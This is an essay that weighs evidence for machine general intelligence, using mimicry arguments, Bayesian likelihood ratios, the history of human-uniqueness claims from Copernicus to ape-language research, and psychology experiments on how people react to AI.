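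He is right, and we already reason this way about people. An examiner will judge a brilliant essay differently after learning that the candidate had a phone under the desk, even though the essay is the same. We infer other people's understanding from their behaviour, as Chen and colleagues say, but we also rely on background knowledge about where the behaviour came from. We rarely notice this because the background is nearly always the same.

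Maudlin goes too far, however, when he moves from how we should weigh outputs to what the models are. Another reader objected that a system might work differently from us and still do so well that we should call it intelligent. Maudlin rejected this and added that language models prove an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be smaller than the visible universe. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is what Chen and colleagues dispute.

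Maudlin's comparison with fruit also suggests that, rather than remain permanently in doubt about machines, we should look for a test that an imitation would fail. A shopper who suspects that an apple is wax can cut it open or plant the seeds. Maudlin doesn't name a similar test for machines in his comments.

### Systems designed to resemble us

Maudlin's fake fruit is an example of mimicry. *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel and Pober, 2026) explains why mimicry weakens evidence. The monarch butterfly's wing pattern is a good sign that it is toxic, and birds learn to avoid it. In the standard account, the viceroy evolved a similar pattern because it deters the same birds. The viceroy's pattern isn't a good sign that it is toxic, because the best explanation of the pattern is how birds react to monarchs, and that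 explanation would hold whether or not the viceroy was toxic.

People who say "hello" normally intend to greet someone, but a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on makes the sound because its designers knew children would take it as a greeting.

Schwitzgebel and Pober think that language models are a more complicated version of the toy. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, engineers adjust a model only to match human text. If ChatGPT says that Sacramento is the capital of California, the best explanation is that people have written this. If people had written something else, the model would have said something else, even if the capital were the same. We can infer that a person who gives this answer knows it, but we need a further argument to infer the same about the model. A child who learns the word for an object by hearing her father say it is also copying,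 but she says the word because she has connected it with the object in front of her. Salvaggio's objection to signs of thought made to order relies on a similar idea, though he draws a stronger conclusion.

Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude only that mimicry removes the usual reason for inferring the hidden trait from the visible one, not that the hidden trait is absent. A viceroy might be toxic too, and a language model might acquire internal states like ours because that is a good way to match our text. Someone who thinks the trait is present has to find direct evidence of it or show that the behaviour would be impossible without it.

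Their argument is mainly about consciousness, and it applies less well to general intelligence, partly because training now involves more than imitation. Schwitzgebel and Pober acknowledge that models are no longer pure mimics, since after pretraining companies also reward them for factually correct answers and for reaching goals. They still think imitation is the main reason the models' text resembles ours. They say their argument would no longer apply to models trained mainly by acting in the world.

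Mimicry requires the visible sign to be distinct from the thing it indicates. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that if you hold up three fingers and I copy you, I really am holding up three fingers. Likewise, a machine that produces a correct proof has really proved the theorem, unless it got the proof from somewhere else. They also note that a sceptic can use their argument against AI consciousness while granting that AI might match or surpass humans in the overall sophistication of its behaviour, so one could accept the argument and still believe that Astra is generally intelligent.

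*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) takes the opposite view about consciousness. It imagines a machine that behaves exactly as a person would in every interaction, with the right timing, emotion and rapport. The paper argues that anyone who treats this machine differently from a person must be relying on something outside the interaction, which it equates with a metaphysical commitment. It concludes that if we suspend judgement about the machine, we should also suspend judgement about one another.

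This is a good challenge to anyone who can't say why they treat the two differently. But information from outside the interaction can be ordinary historical fact rather than metaphysics. We know that engineers trained a system to match human text, much as we might know that a shop sells wax apples, and we know of no such fact about our neighbours.

### The difference in numbers

We can make the disagreement more exact with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To update a belief, we multiply the odds we started with by this ratio:

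new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The hypothesis is that whoever gave an answer has real competence in the subject that would carry over to new questions. Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, for both a person and a machine, so that only the evidence differs. All the figures in this example are invented for illustration.

| Observation | Chance of it with competence | Chance of it without | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability of competence |
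|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person gives a fluent, correct answer | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 225 to 1 | 99.6% |
| A system trained on human text gives the same answer | 90% | 30% | 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The system solves a problem shown to be absent from its training | 90% | 2% | 45 | 45 to 4 | 92% |

People who don't understand a subject rarely give a fluent and correct account of it, so the person's answer is very strong evidence of understanding. A system trained on thousands of similar accounts might well give one without any competence that carries over to other problems. After the same answer, we are therefore almost certain about the person but undecided about the machine. This isn't prejudice, because we started with the same odds for both and updated them by the same rule.

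But the doubt about the machine comes from one explanation, that it copied the answer. That explanation is much less plausible when the problem was absent from training, so the gap between the person and the machine has to shrink. In the example, it falls from about 57 percentage points to 8. A doubter who would still give the novel solution a ratio of 3 needs another explanation of how the machine found it.

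We can also use this arithmetic to examine Chen and colleagues' claim that evidence accumulates. If three fluent answers were independent, we could multiply their ratios to get 27, and the machine's probability would rise to 87%. But they are not independent if similar passages in the training text explain all three. Once we suspect that a student has the answer book, his tenth correct answer adds little to the evidence from his first. Success at new problems in unrelated fields accumulates much better, because no single source could have supplied all the solutions.

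People can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence without treating it unfairly. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 99 would be only 31% confident after the novel solution. A second solution, if it was independent and equally strong, would raise his confidence to 95%. He may reasonably ask for more evidence than someone who started out more confident, but each solution should raise the confidence of both.

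Failures work the same way. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a system is competent, and that a competent system would fail a certain test 5% of the time and an incompetent one 95% of the time. A failure then lowers our estimate to about 1%. If the test is so badly suited to machines that even a competent one would fail 60% of the time, the same failure lowers our estimate only to about 14%. People who commit auxiliary oversight use the first calculation when they should use the second.

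### Novel problems and a look inside

Companies train models on so much text that it is often hard to show a problem was absent from training. Hidden puzzles, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games that the best models now solve, make this easier, and so do open problems. The autumn's mathematics is stronger evidence still, because nobody had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for a model to copy. The model may have combined techniques from its training, but mathematicians also combine techniques they have learned.

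These results are strong evidence that some machines have real competence in mathematics. They are weaker evidence of general intelligence, because success at hard tasks predicts other abilities less well in machines than in people. So when a person and a machine produce the same proof, a sceptic can still draw different conclusions about what else each can do.

Looking inside a system can sometimes settle whether it is copying. Millière and Rathkopf describe research on networks that learned modular addition, the kind we do on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda and colleagues found that a network could form a general method while answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with it. The network did better on new sums once it had shed those answers, so a tester who looked only at its scores before then would have underestimated it. Zhong and colleagues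 later found that one network can contain several methods for the same task, some more general than others. Asking whether a system copies or understands may therefore be too simple, even for addition.

Researchers have also begun to study language models in this way. Buckner wrote in the February discussion at Daily Nous that they can now responsibly say these models do something like following an algorithm. They establish this by changing a model's internal activity and observing what happens to its output. The intervention matters because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, a pattern inside a network can look meaningful but contribute little to what the network does.

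A model's written reasoning is less reliable evidence of its mechanism. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2024 analysis finding that models draw on the intermediate steps they write out. But Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, cite an earlier finding that examples made of random tokens could improve performance as much as step-by-step reasoning did. They suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps partly because it steers a model towards the parts of its training text where people explain solutions. If so, a page of sensible steps may help a model reach the right answer without accurately recording how it got there.

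These studies of mechanisms all predate Astra, and the clearest of them concern small networks that do one kind of arithmetic. For systems from late 2026, performance on new problems is still much better evidence of competence than anything researchers have found inside them.

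## The comparison with Copernicus, Darwin and the great chain of being

In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, Chen and colleagues end their case for machine general intelligence by writing that Copernicus displaced humans from the centre of the cosmos, Darwin displaced them from a privileged place in nature, and Turing suggested they might not embody the only way to be intelligent. They don't offer this history as evidence about any machine, but it is easy to argue from it that people resisted earlier discoveries that made them less special, those discoveries were true, and so people who resist this one are probably wrong too. Whether the argument works depends on what people believed about themselves before Copernicus and Darwin, why they resisted, and which episodes belong on the list.

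### The great chain of being

From the Middle Ages to the late eighteenth century, most educated Europeans pictured nature as a single ladder. In *The Great Chain of Being*, Lovejoy (1936) traced this picture to three ideas from Greek philosophy.

Arthur Lovejoy called one of the ideas behind the great chain of being plenitude. In the *Timaeus*, Plato argued that the maker of the world was good and so didn't begrudge existence to anything that could have it. On this view, every possible kind of creature exists, because a world that lacked one would be incomplete.

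The idea of continuity came from Aristotle, who observed that nature passes from lifeless things to plants, and from plants to animals, by steps too small to mark a boundary. He noted that some sea creatures live fixed to a rock and could be either plant or animal. He thought bats fell between walking and flying animals, and apes between humans and four-footed beasts. Later philosophers derived continuity from plenitude, arguing that if a kind of creature could exist between two others, it must exist, so there are no gaps.

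Gradation is the ranking of everything from lower to higher. Aristotle ranked living things by the powers of their souls. Plants can only feed and grow, animals can also sense, and humans can also reason. Later thinkers combined the three ideas into a chain that runs from things that barely exist up to God, in which each link differs from its neighbours by the least possible amount.

This chain placed angels above humans, and some writers filled other planets with happier and wiser beings. The poet Alexander Pope placed humans on an "isthmus of a middle state", as the highest animals but among the lowest creatures that can reason. He used the chain to preach against pride, and Lovejoy thinks its main effect in the eighteenth century was to make people conscious of their littleness. Someone who believed in the chain already accepted that there were better minds than ours, and would have been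 surprised only that people could make one.

Continuity also narrowed the gap between humans and animals long before anyone accepted evolution. Soame Jenyns, an eighteenth-century English writer, thought that reason in dogs, monkeys and chimpanzees came so close to the lowest human reason that the two were hard to tell apart. He narrowed the gap partly by degrading other people, ranking the Khoikhoi of southern Africa, whom he called "Hottentots", just above the apes, with Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton at the top.

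A language model doesn't fit on Aristotle's ladder. He held that anything that can reason can also feed, grow and sense, but a model does some of the work of reasoning without those other powers. Brian Christian, who wrote a book on what AI teaches us about being human, noticed this before such models existed. *Humans' not-so singular status* (Science News, 2012) reports his remark that AI finds it hardest to master skills we share with other animals, such as recognising objects and finding a way through space. Philosophers had dismissed those skills for two thousand years as unimportant to being human because animals had them too.

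Asking whether Astra ranks above or below us assumes a single ranking that may not exist. Aristotle seems to have doubted that there is one, since he saw that one creature can be superior to another in one respect and inferior in another.

### Darwin's difference of degree and Wallace's exception

In the traditional picture, species were fixed, and apes resembled humans because the world had to be full. Charles Darwin proposed instead that apes and humans had inherited their resemblances from common ancestors. He said almost nothing about humans in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), but in *The Descent of Man* (1871) he argued that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals, though great, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind".

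Darwin argued for this by looking in animals for the beginnings of each ability that people considered uniquely human. He found memory, curiosity, imitation and some reasoning. He also pointed out that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is much wider than the gap between an ape and a human, and that countless intermediate creatures fill the wider one. He thought conscience was the most important difference between humans and animals, but that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire one if its intellect became nearly as developed as ours.

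A difference of degree can still matter a great deal. Water at 99°C and steam at 101°C are only two degrees apart, but only the steam can drive a steam turbine. Darwin gave good reasons to think that the human mind arose by small steps, but it could still do things that no other animal's mind can. His argument also relies on common descent, and we share no ancestors with computers, so it supports the case for machine intelligence only indirectly. If an unguided natural process produced our minds, they don't need a supernatural ingredient that engineers couldn't supply.

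Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, refused to apply it to the human intellect. He argued in 1869 and 1870 that selection gives a creature only as much ability as it needs to survive. He thought hunter-gatherers had brains almost as good as a philosopher's but little use for them, whereas selection would have given them brains only slightly better than an ape's. He concluded that "a superior intelligence" had guided human development. Darwin wrote to him that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child".

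Wallace had recently become a spiritualist, so he had a motive for exempting the mind from natural selection. Even so, his premises were more generous than those of many contemporaries, since he didn't place other peoples between Europeans and apes, as Jenyns had. His argument fails because he underestimated how much thought it takes to track an animal or get along in a small group, and because he overlooked that an ability which evolves for one purpose can serve others.

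Language models, which picked up many other abilities while learning to predict text, are a modern example of the second point. They show that a process that rewards one narrow thing can produce abilities far beyond it, although they don't show how the human brain evolved. Wallace's argument requires that no such process can do this.

### What people learned from apes

In the mid-twentieth century, many anthropologists defined humans as the animal that makes tools. In 1960 Jane Goodall, who was observing wild chimpanzees at Gombe in what is now Tanzania, saw one push grass stems into a termite mound and eat the insects that clung to them. She also saw chimpanzees make tools by stripping the leaves from twigs to make the twigs fit the holes. Louis Leakey, the anthropologist who had sent her there, replied that now "we must redefine tool, redefine man, or accept chimpanzees as humans".

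People redefined man, which looks like the AI effect applied to chimpanzees instead of computers. They were right not to accept chimpanzees as humans, since the mistake had been to define a species by a single skill. But they had less excuse for believing that only humans used tools. Darwin mentioned in 1871 that wild chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, and hardly anyone followed this up for almost ninety years. The episode is good evidence that people can be confident about human uniqueness without having looked for evidence against it.

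The dispute over ape language turned out differently. In 1966, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching signs from American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned more than a hundred, and when she saw a swan she reportedly signed "water" and "bird". Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show that an ape could make sentences. He named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thought that only humans had grammar.

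Terrace and his colleagues reported in 1979 on more than 19,000 of Nim's combinations of signs. Many had looked like sentences at first, but they didn't grow longer and more complex over time as a child's sentences do, and videotapes showed that Nim was often copying what his teacher had just signed. His longest combination, 16 signs, was a repetitive request for an orange. Terrace concluded, against his own hopes, that Nim had no grammar.

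The Gardners objected that Terrace had taught Nim in a bare classroom with a long succession of teachers, so Nim might have been capable of more than he showed. Later work suggests they were partly right. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh gave a bonobo named Kanzi 660 spoken requests, many too odd for him to have learned the response by rote. He carried out 72% correctly, against 66% for a two-year-old girl. Apes can therefore understand much more than Nim showed, but none has yet produced sentences like those of a typical three-year-old. The narrower claim that only humans produce language at that level has survived a serious attempt to refute it.

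The primatologist Frans de Waal thought his colleagues were too reluctant to describe apes in human terms. In the 1990s he coined the word "anthropodenial" for "blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals". When two chimpanzees kiss after a fight, some scientists would record only "post-conflict contact", while de Waal called it reconciliation. He argued that if closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that similar mental processes, inherited from a common ancestor, produce the behavior.

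De Waal's argument about chimpanzees is a good one, but it depends on shared ancestry, so people who accuse others of denying machine intelligence can't use it. A language model resembles us because engineers trained it on our writing, which makes the resemblance harder to interpret. Someone may be guilty of something like anthropodenial about machines, but de Waal's argument doesn't establish that.

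*Darwin's Mistake* (2008), by Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli, is the strongest modern defence of a real gap between humans and animals. They accept that humans evolved from apes but deny that our minds differ from those of other animals only in degree. In their view, many animals can learn relations they can perceive, such as whether two pictures are the same, but only humans reason about relations between relations. For instance, we can see that a key is to a lock as a password is to an account, although a key looks nothing like a password.

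Other researchers disputed this at the time, and in 2015 a team reported that crows could match pairs of pictures by the relation within each pair. Even if Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli are right about animals, the gap they describe is between those who can reason about abstract relations and those who can't, and a machine could be on the human side. Holyoak later co-wrote the study by Webb and colleagues in which language models did well at analogies. So a person can argue that humans are unique among animals and still credit a machine with the ability he thinks animals lack. It would be hard to explain both conclusions by a wish to keep humans special.

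### From Freud's three blows to a fourth revolution

Sigmund Freud gave the best-known list of humiliations in a 1917 essay, where he wrote that science had dealt three blows to human self-love. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that humans are animals. The third blow came from psychoanalysis, Freud's own theory, in which the ego "is not master in its own house" because unconscious wishes govern much of what we do. He thought so many people rejected his work because this last blow hurt the most.

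The list therefore began as Freud's explanation of why people disagreed with him. It was convenient because it let him attribute criticism to wounded pride instead of answering it. Psychologists now agree that much of the mind works unconsciously, but many reject large parts of Freud's account of what the unconscious contains, including some that his early critics had objected to. At least one of the three cases, Freud's own, is thus a poor example of people resisting a truth out of vanity.

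The historian Bruce Mazlish extended the list in *The Fourth Discontinuity*, a 1967 article that he later expanded into a book. He wrote about discontinuities instead of wounds, meaning the sharp breaks people had imagined between the Earth and the heavens, between humans and animals, and between the rational mind and its primitive depths. Mazlish thought science had closed all three, and that we would also have to give up the supposed break between humans and machines.

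The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls Turing's work the fourth revolution. In his 2014 book of that name, he argues that computers have displaced us from our privileged position in logical reasoning and information processing. Yet he doesn't believe that AI is intelligent. He describes it as agency without intelligence, meaning that it can succeed without intelligence at tasks that would require intelligence if we did them. These views seem consistent, so someone can add computers to Freud's list without accepting machine general intelligence.

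The most ambitious recent version of the comparison is by Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton. They describe AI as a fourth "decentering" revolution, which displaces humans from the apex of intelligence. However, they say they are not claiming broad "cognitive superiority" for machines, and that their argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious. They also think human dignity can rest on qualities such as ethical responsiveness instead of cognitive supremacy.

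They give two main kinds of reason. First, they define intelligence as a capacity to do certain things, which many kinds of system could have. Second, they give examples, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo. Both programs are superhuman at one task but useless at nearly everything else, so they are evidence of skill, not general intelligence. Astra, which came out seven months later, would have been a better example. The strength of the definition and the examples doesn't depend on the comparison with Copernicus.

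Cambria and colleagues also use psychoanalysis to explain how people react to AI. Some people treat it as a mere tool and insist that it leaves real understanding untouched, while others imagine a rival that will take over. They call both reactions defensive. But someone may conclude from the evidence that AI is overrated or dangerous. Hinton himself has warned since 2023 that machines might take control from people, and it would be wrong to dismiss his warning as a defensive reaction.

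Other lists leave out Freud or add more cases. *Anthroponormativity* (2026), a personal essay, goes from Copernicus to Darwin to Turing and argues that we are blind to minds unlike our own. It counts slime moulds and financial markets among these "unexpected minds" and suggests that the weather may be a borderline case. By a standard this broad, it would be surprising if Astra didn't have a mind, but having one would be little evidence of general intelligence.

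### Whether the centre was a place of honour

All these lists start with Copernicus, and many historians think that people have misunderstood how his work affected human pride. Physics Today's *The Copernican Myths* quotes two eminent scientists, the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky and the astronomer Martin Rees, who both gave the usual account that Copernicus dethroned the Earth. This account assumes that people had considered the centre of the universe a place of honour.

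*The great Copernican cliché* (Danielson, 2001) argues that people before Copernicus saw the centre of the universe as a lowly place. In Aristotle's physics, heavy and coarse matter sinks to the centre, and the Earth is there because it is made of the heaviest matter. The heavens above are pure and unchanging. The medieval Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides wrote that things become darker and more inert the nearer they are to the centre. Dante put hell inside the Earth, with Satan frozen at the middle. In 1568, 25 years after Copernicus published his theory, Michel de Montaigne still described humans as living in the dirt and filth of the world, on the lowest storey of the house.

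Early supporters of Copernicus therefore thought that he had raised humanity's status. Galileo welcomed the conclusion that the Earth is not "the sump where the universe's filth and ephemera collect". Johannes Kepler thought that a moving Earth gave humans the best place from which to study the planets. He felt sorry for the inhabitants of Jupiter and supposed that they had been given four moons to console them. In 1640, the English writer John Wilkins was still answering opponents who said the Earth was too vile to be anywhere but the centre.

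Danielson finds the dethronement story only after this. Its most influential teller was the French populariser Bernard de Fontenelle, who praised Copernicus for humbling human vanity. Danielson suspects that once people pictured the glorious Sun at the centre, they came to think of the centre as glorious and assumed that everyone always had. He also suspects that modern people like the story because it makes them feel superior to the Middle Ages, though he admits he can't prove it. If he is right, the people who usually accuse others of motivated reasoning are engaging in it too.

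Medieval Christians had other grounds for feeling important. As Lovejoy explains, they believed that only the Earth had rational creatures whose eternal fate was still undecided, and that God had become a man here to save them. Copernicus did not challenge these beliefs. The serious threat was the idea that other planets and other suns had inhabitants, because theologians then had to ask whether Christ had died on each of them.

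Before the nineteenth century, nobody had what we would now call scientific evidence for inhabitants of other planets. People believed in them mainly because of plenitude, the idea that a generous God would not leave a suitable world empty. Some also argued from analogy. In 1621 the English scholar Robert Burton set out the argument that if the Earth moves round the Sun, it is a planet like the others, and so the others must have inhabitants too. As far as anyone can tell, none of the other planets Burton knew has any. In this case, people who were eager to deny that we are special accepted a false conclusion on weak evidence.

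The comparison with Copernicus can still be made in a modified form, in which he helped to remove a false boundary. Mazlish understood him this way, and this version doesn't depend on whether anyone felt humiliated. Aristotle had taught that the Earth and the heavens differ in kind, which is hard to maintain if the Earth is a planet. Astronomers were also giving up this teaching for other reasons, above all because the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe studied a new star that appeared in 1572 in the supposedly unchanging heavens.

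The mathematician Terence Tao makes a similar comparison. In an interview quoted in *Copernicus Returns*, he says that progress often comes from deleting an assumption, and that we are now discovering "very different types of intelligence" with different strengths and weaknesses. This seems a sensible description of machines that prove theorems but do office work badly. Tao bases it on what the machines do, however, and uses Copernicus only as a comparison.

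### The missing stellar parallax

Many opponents of Copernicus had a good scientific objection, though people often remember them as priests who refused to look through a telescope. If you hold up a finger and close each eye in turn, the finger seems to jump against the wall behind it, an effect called parallax. If the Earth goes round the Sun, we see the stars in June from a place about 300 million kilometres from where we see them in December, so the nearer stars should seem to shift against the more distant ones.

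Astronomers looked for the shift and didn't find it, including Tycho, the best observer of his time, who could measure a star's position to about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. The Copernicans replied that the stars must be too far away for the shift to be visible. They were right, but their reply sounded like an excuse, and it led to another difficulty.

To the naked eye, a middling star seemed to be about an arcminute wide. If the star showed no shift of that size as the Earth moved around the Sun, then the Earth's whole orbit, seen from the star, would look less than an arcminute wide. The distance is the same in both directions, so the star would have to be wider than the Earth's orbit, and far wider than the Sun. Christoph Rothmann, a Copernican, answered that no size was too great for an infinite Creator, which is hardly a better argument than those of the other side. Astronomers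 understood only much later that the apparent width of a star is an illusion, which arises as light passes through the air and into an eye or a telescope.

Tycho preferred a system in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. It predicted no yearly shift in the stars' positions and did not require the stars to be giant. According to Danielson and Graney (2014), the observational evidence of the time supported it. Galileo's discovery in 1610 that Venus has phases like the Moon's ruled out Ptolemy's system but was compatible with Tycho's. Cambria and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call Galileo's observations irrefutable evidence that the Earth was not at the centre.

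Better physics and better instruments eventually settled the question. Newton's theory of gravity made it very hard to believe that the massive Sun circled the little Earth. In the 1720s James Bradley discovered that starlight seems to arrive at a slant because the Earth is moving, just as rain seems to slant towards someone who is running. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a parallax, for a star called 61 Cygni. Over the year, the star shifts by about a third of an arcsecond to either side of its average position, a total swing as wide as a two-centimetre coin looks from six and a half kilometres away. Tycho's instruments would have had to be around a hundred times more accurate to detect it.

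Almost three centuries passed between Copernicus's book and Bessel's measurement of stellar parallax. Tycho was wrong that the Earth stood still, but his position was reasonable, and pointing to his pride or his fondness for the old cosmos would not have refuted it. People who doubt machine general intelligence because nobody has shown a model learning a job over a year may be in a similar position. The evidence they are waiting for could be missing because the tests are too crude to detect it. This has happened with the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, where Astra's score rose sharply when the testers changed the harness.

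Sometimes, however, a sign is missing because the thing isn't there. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Observers searched for it for decades, and its defenders could always say that it was too small or too close to the Sun to be seen. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the irregularity without an extra planet. Someone who had concluded from the case of stellar parallax that we should always trust the theory and wait for better instruments would have kept looking for Vulcan.

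### Counting the past losses

Even if each episode is complicated, several of them together might form a pattern. We can make this precise with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for predicting the next case from past ones. If people have challenged n claims to human uniqueness, and s of them have turned out to be false, then

chance that the next claim is false = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

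Laplace's rule assumes that, before we look at any cases, every rate of failure from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With no cases, its estimate is 1/2. Each case moves the estimate towards the rate observed so far.

| Which cases count | Claims lost | Chance that the next is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Freud's list | 3 of 3 | 4/5 |
| Copernicus and Darwin, as in Chen and colleagues | 2 of 2 | 3/4 |
| Copernicus, Darwin, computers and neuroscience, as in Science News | 4 of 4 | 5/6 |
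| Darwin alone | 1 of 1 | 2/3 |
| Freud's list and three claims that have survived | 3 of 6 | 1/2 |

The three surviving claims in the last row are that no other animal produces sentences with a child's grammar, that no other animal reasons about relations between relations, and that no other planet in the solar system has a civilisation. Someone impressed by the crows would move the second of these to the losses, which makes 4 losses out of 6 and a chance of 5/8. Someone persuaded by the historians would drop Copernicus, and someone with a low opinion of psychoanalysis would drop Freud. The list in Science News begs the question, because it already counts computers' victories as a loss for humans. The result therefore depends on the choice of cases, and people who choose them after making up their minds will find what they expect.

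Famous lists also include only losses, because a loss makes a good story. They leave out human distinctions that held up when scientists checked them, such as the ability to make fire. Laplace's rule also treats the cases as interchangeable. But a place in space, a line of descent and a talent for mathematics are very different things to lose, and it isn't clear why losing one should make losing another more likely.

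A sceptic can use the same calculation to argue the opposite, starting from failed predictions about machines. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected researchers to solve most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. All three predictions were too optimistic, so by Laplace's rule the chance that the next bold claim about machines is premature is also 4/5.

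The most serious problem is that even a sound induction would show only that humans will probably lose their claim to be the only general intelligence one day, not that a particular machine is intelligent. Suppose the chance is 4/5. A philosopher could have calculated that from Freud's list in 1950, but he would have been badly mistaken to conclude that the computers of the time were probably intelligent. The figure is the same for those computers as for Astra, so it can't help us tell them apart.

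We can use the history as a starting point, but good direct evidence soon makes it unimportant. Suppose a machine's test results are 45 times as likely if it has general intelligence as if it doesn't. Someone who was 80% confident that it has general intelligence would become 99.4% confident, and someone who was 50% confident would become 97.8% confident. If the results were equally likely either way, neither person's confidence would change, and their disagreement would still rest on the history.

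### What the history can support

Learned people believed that only humans use tools, and for decades few of them checked, even though Darwin had told them where to look. This is reason to suspect that people today also make some claims about machines without checking. Anyone who is sure that no machine can do something ought to find out whether one has been tested on it recently, and whether ordinary people can do it.

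The warning is about how carefully people examine the evidence, so it can't replace examining it. It also applies beyond the defenders of human uniqueness, since Burton was careless in the other direction when he supposed that the planets were inhabited. We can't tell from the history how many of today's doubters the warning fits. Some may resemble the anthropologists who overlooked the chimpanzees, and others may resemble Tycho, who was wrong for a good reason.

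## Experiments on whether people deny machines credit to protect human uniqueness

Psychologists can use experiments to study why people doubt machines today, which history can't show. An ideal experiment would make some participants feel more threatened as humans than others, show everyone the same performance by a machine, and check whether the more threatened participants rated it lower than it deserved. Hardly any studies do all of this.

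Most studies measure one of three reactions: disliking what a machine makes, expecting it to do a job badly, or denying that it is intelligent. These are easy to confuse, but only the third is at issue in this dispute. A reader may find a machine's poems repellent and still think the machine clever, and a driver may trust a satnav's directions without considering it intelligent. Some prominent experiments instead measure what people consider essential to being human.

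### What people consider essential to being human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists who were both at Stanford, became interested in the subject when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that people discussing such victories struck them as defensive and steered the conversation towards what AI couldn't yet do. Santoro and Monin turned to social identity theory, which says that people define themselves partly by contrast with other groups. A group that loses one comparison can switch to another, as when fans of a losing football club say they have the best songs. The psychologists predicted people would do the same with AI.

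They drew up a list of twenty human attributes, ten that we share with AI and ten that they considered distinctive of humans.

| Shared with AI | Distinctive of humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
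| Recognising faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

As a check on the list, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. The gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones, as expected. But respondents rated humans as more capable of all twenty, including doing computations, which a pocket calculator does better than nearly everyone. That rating of AI's competence looks too low, but the ratings don't show why. Some respondents may have been thinking of the ability to decide which sum to do.

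In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships. In further experiments, Santoro and Monin considered whether the result came from thinking of something non-human in human terms, or from participants trying to please the researchers. They also found that telling people AI was improving was enough to produce the result. The five studies had 5,111 participants. Santoro and Monin named the result the "AI Effect", but it differs from the pattern Tesler and McCorduck complained about.

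Half of their prediction failed, because people who read about AI did not treat the shared attributes as less essential. Santoro told Simmons that participants did not say logic is less central to human nature, even if humans are no longer the best at it. If participants had downgraded logic because a machine can do it, the result would have been much closer to the AI effect in the older sense.

The rise in the distinctive attributes doesn't have to come from wounded pride either. People who have just read about AI may take a question about what is essential to being human to mean what separates humans from AI, and love and humour are obvious answers to that. Similarly, a Canadian who has just read about the United States will probably describe Canada differently from one who has just read about Norway, without feeling threatened by either country.

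Most importantly, participants in the main experiments rated humans, not machines. Someone who puts more weight on love after reading about AI may do so because he accepts that the machine is intelligent. Santoro and Monin's finding is therefore compatible with the view that humans are special for reasons other than intelligence, and is not evidence that people deny machines intelligence. The finding may also be out of date. In an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say that they gathered their data in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened.

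A later Chinese study, *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu and colleagues, 2025), did find the downgrading that Santoro and Monin had looked for. Its three experiments, with 920 people, were about "agency", the capacity to think and act. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner had very little, and 80 read nothing. All of them then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

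| Group | Robots' agency (1 to 7) | Importance of agency to humans rather than robots (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Read that robots have high agency | 5.18 | 4.65 |
| Read nothing | 4.41 | 5.01 |
| Read that robots have low agency | 3.06 | 5.20 |

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The first group's answers on the importance of agency differed from those of people who read nothing by d = 0.46 and from the third group's by d = 0.59, both about medium.

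This result is hard to interpret because the scale has humans at one end and robots at the other. Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT plans well may rate planning closer to the robot end without thinking it matters less to humans. Even the first group stayed on the human side of the midpoint.

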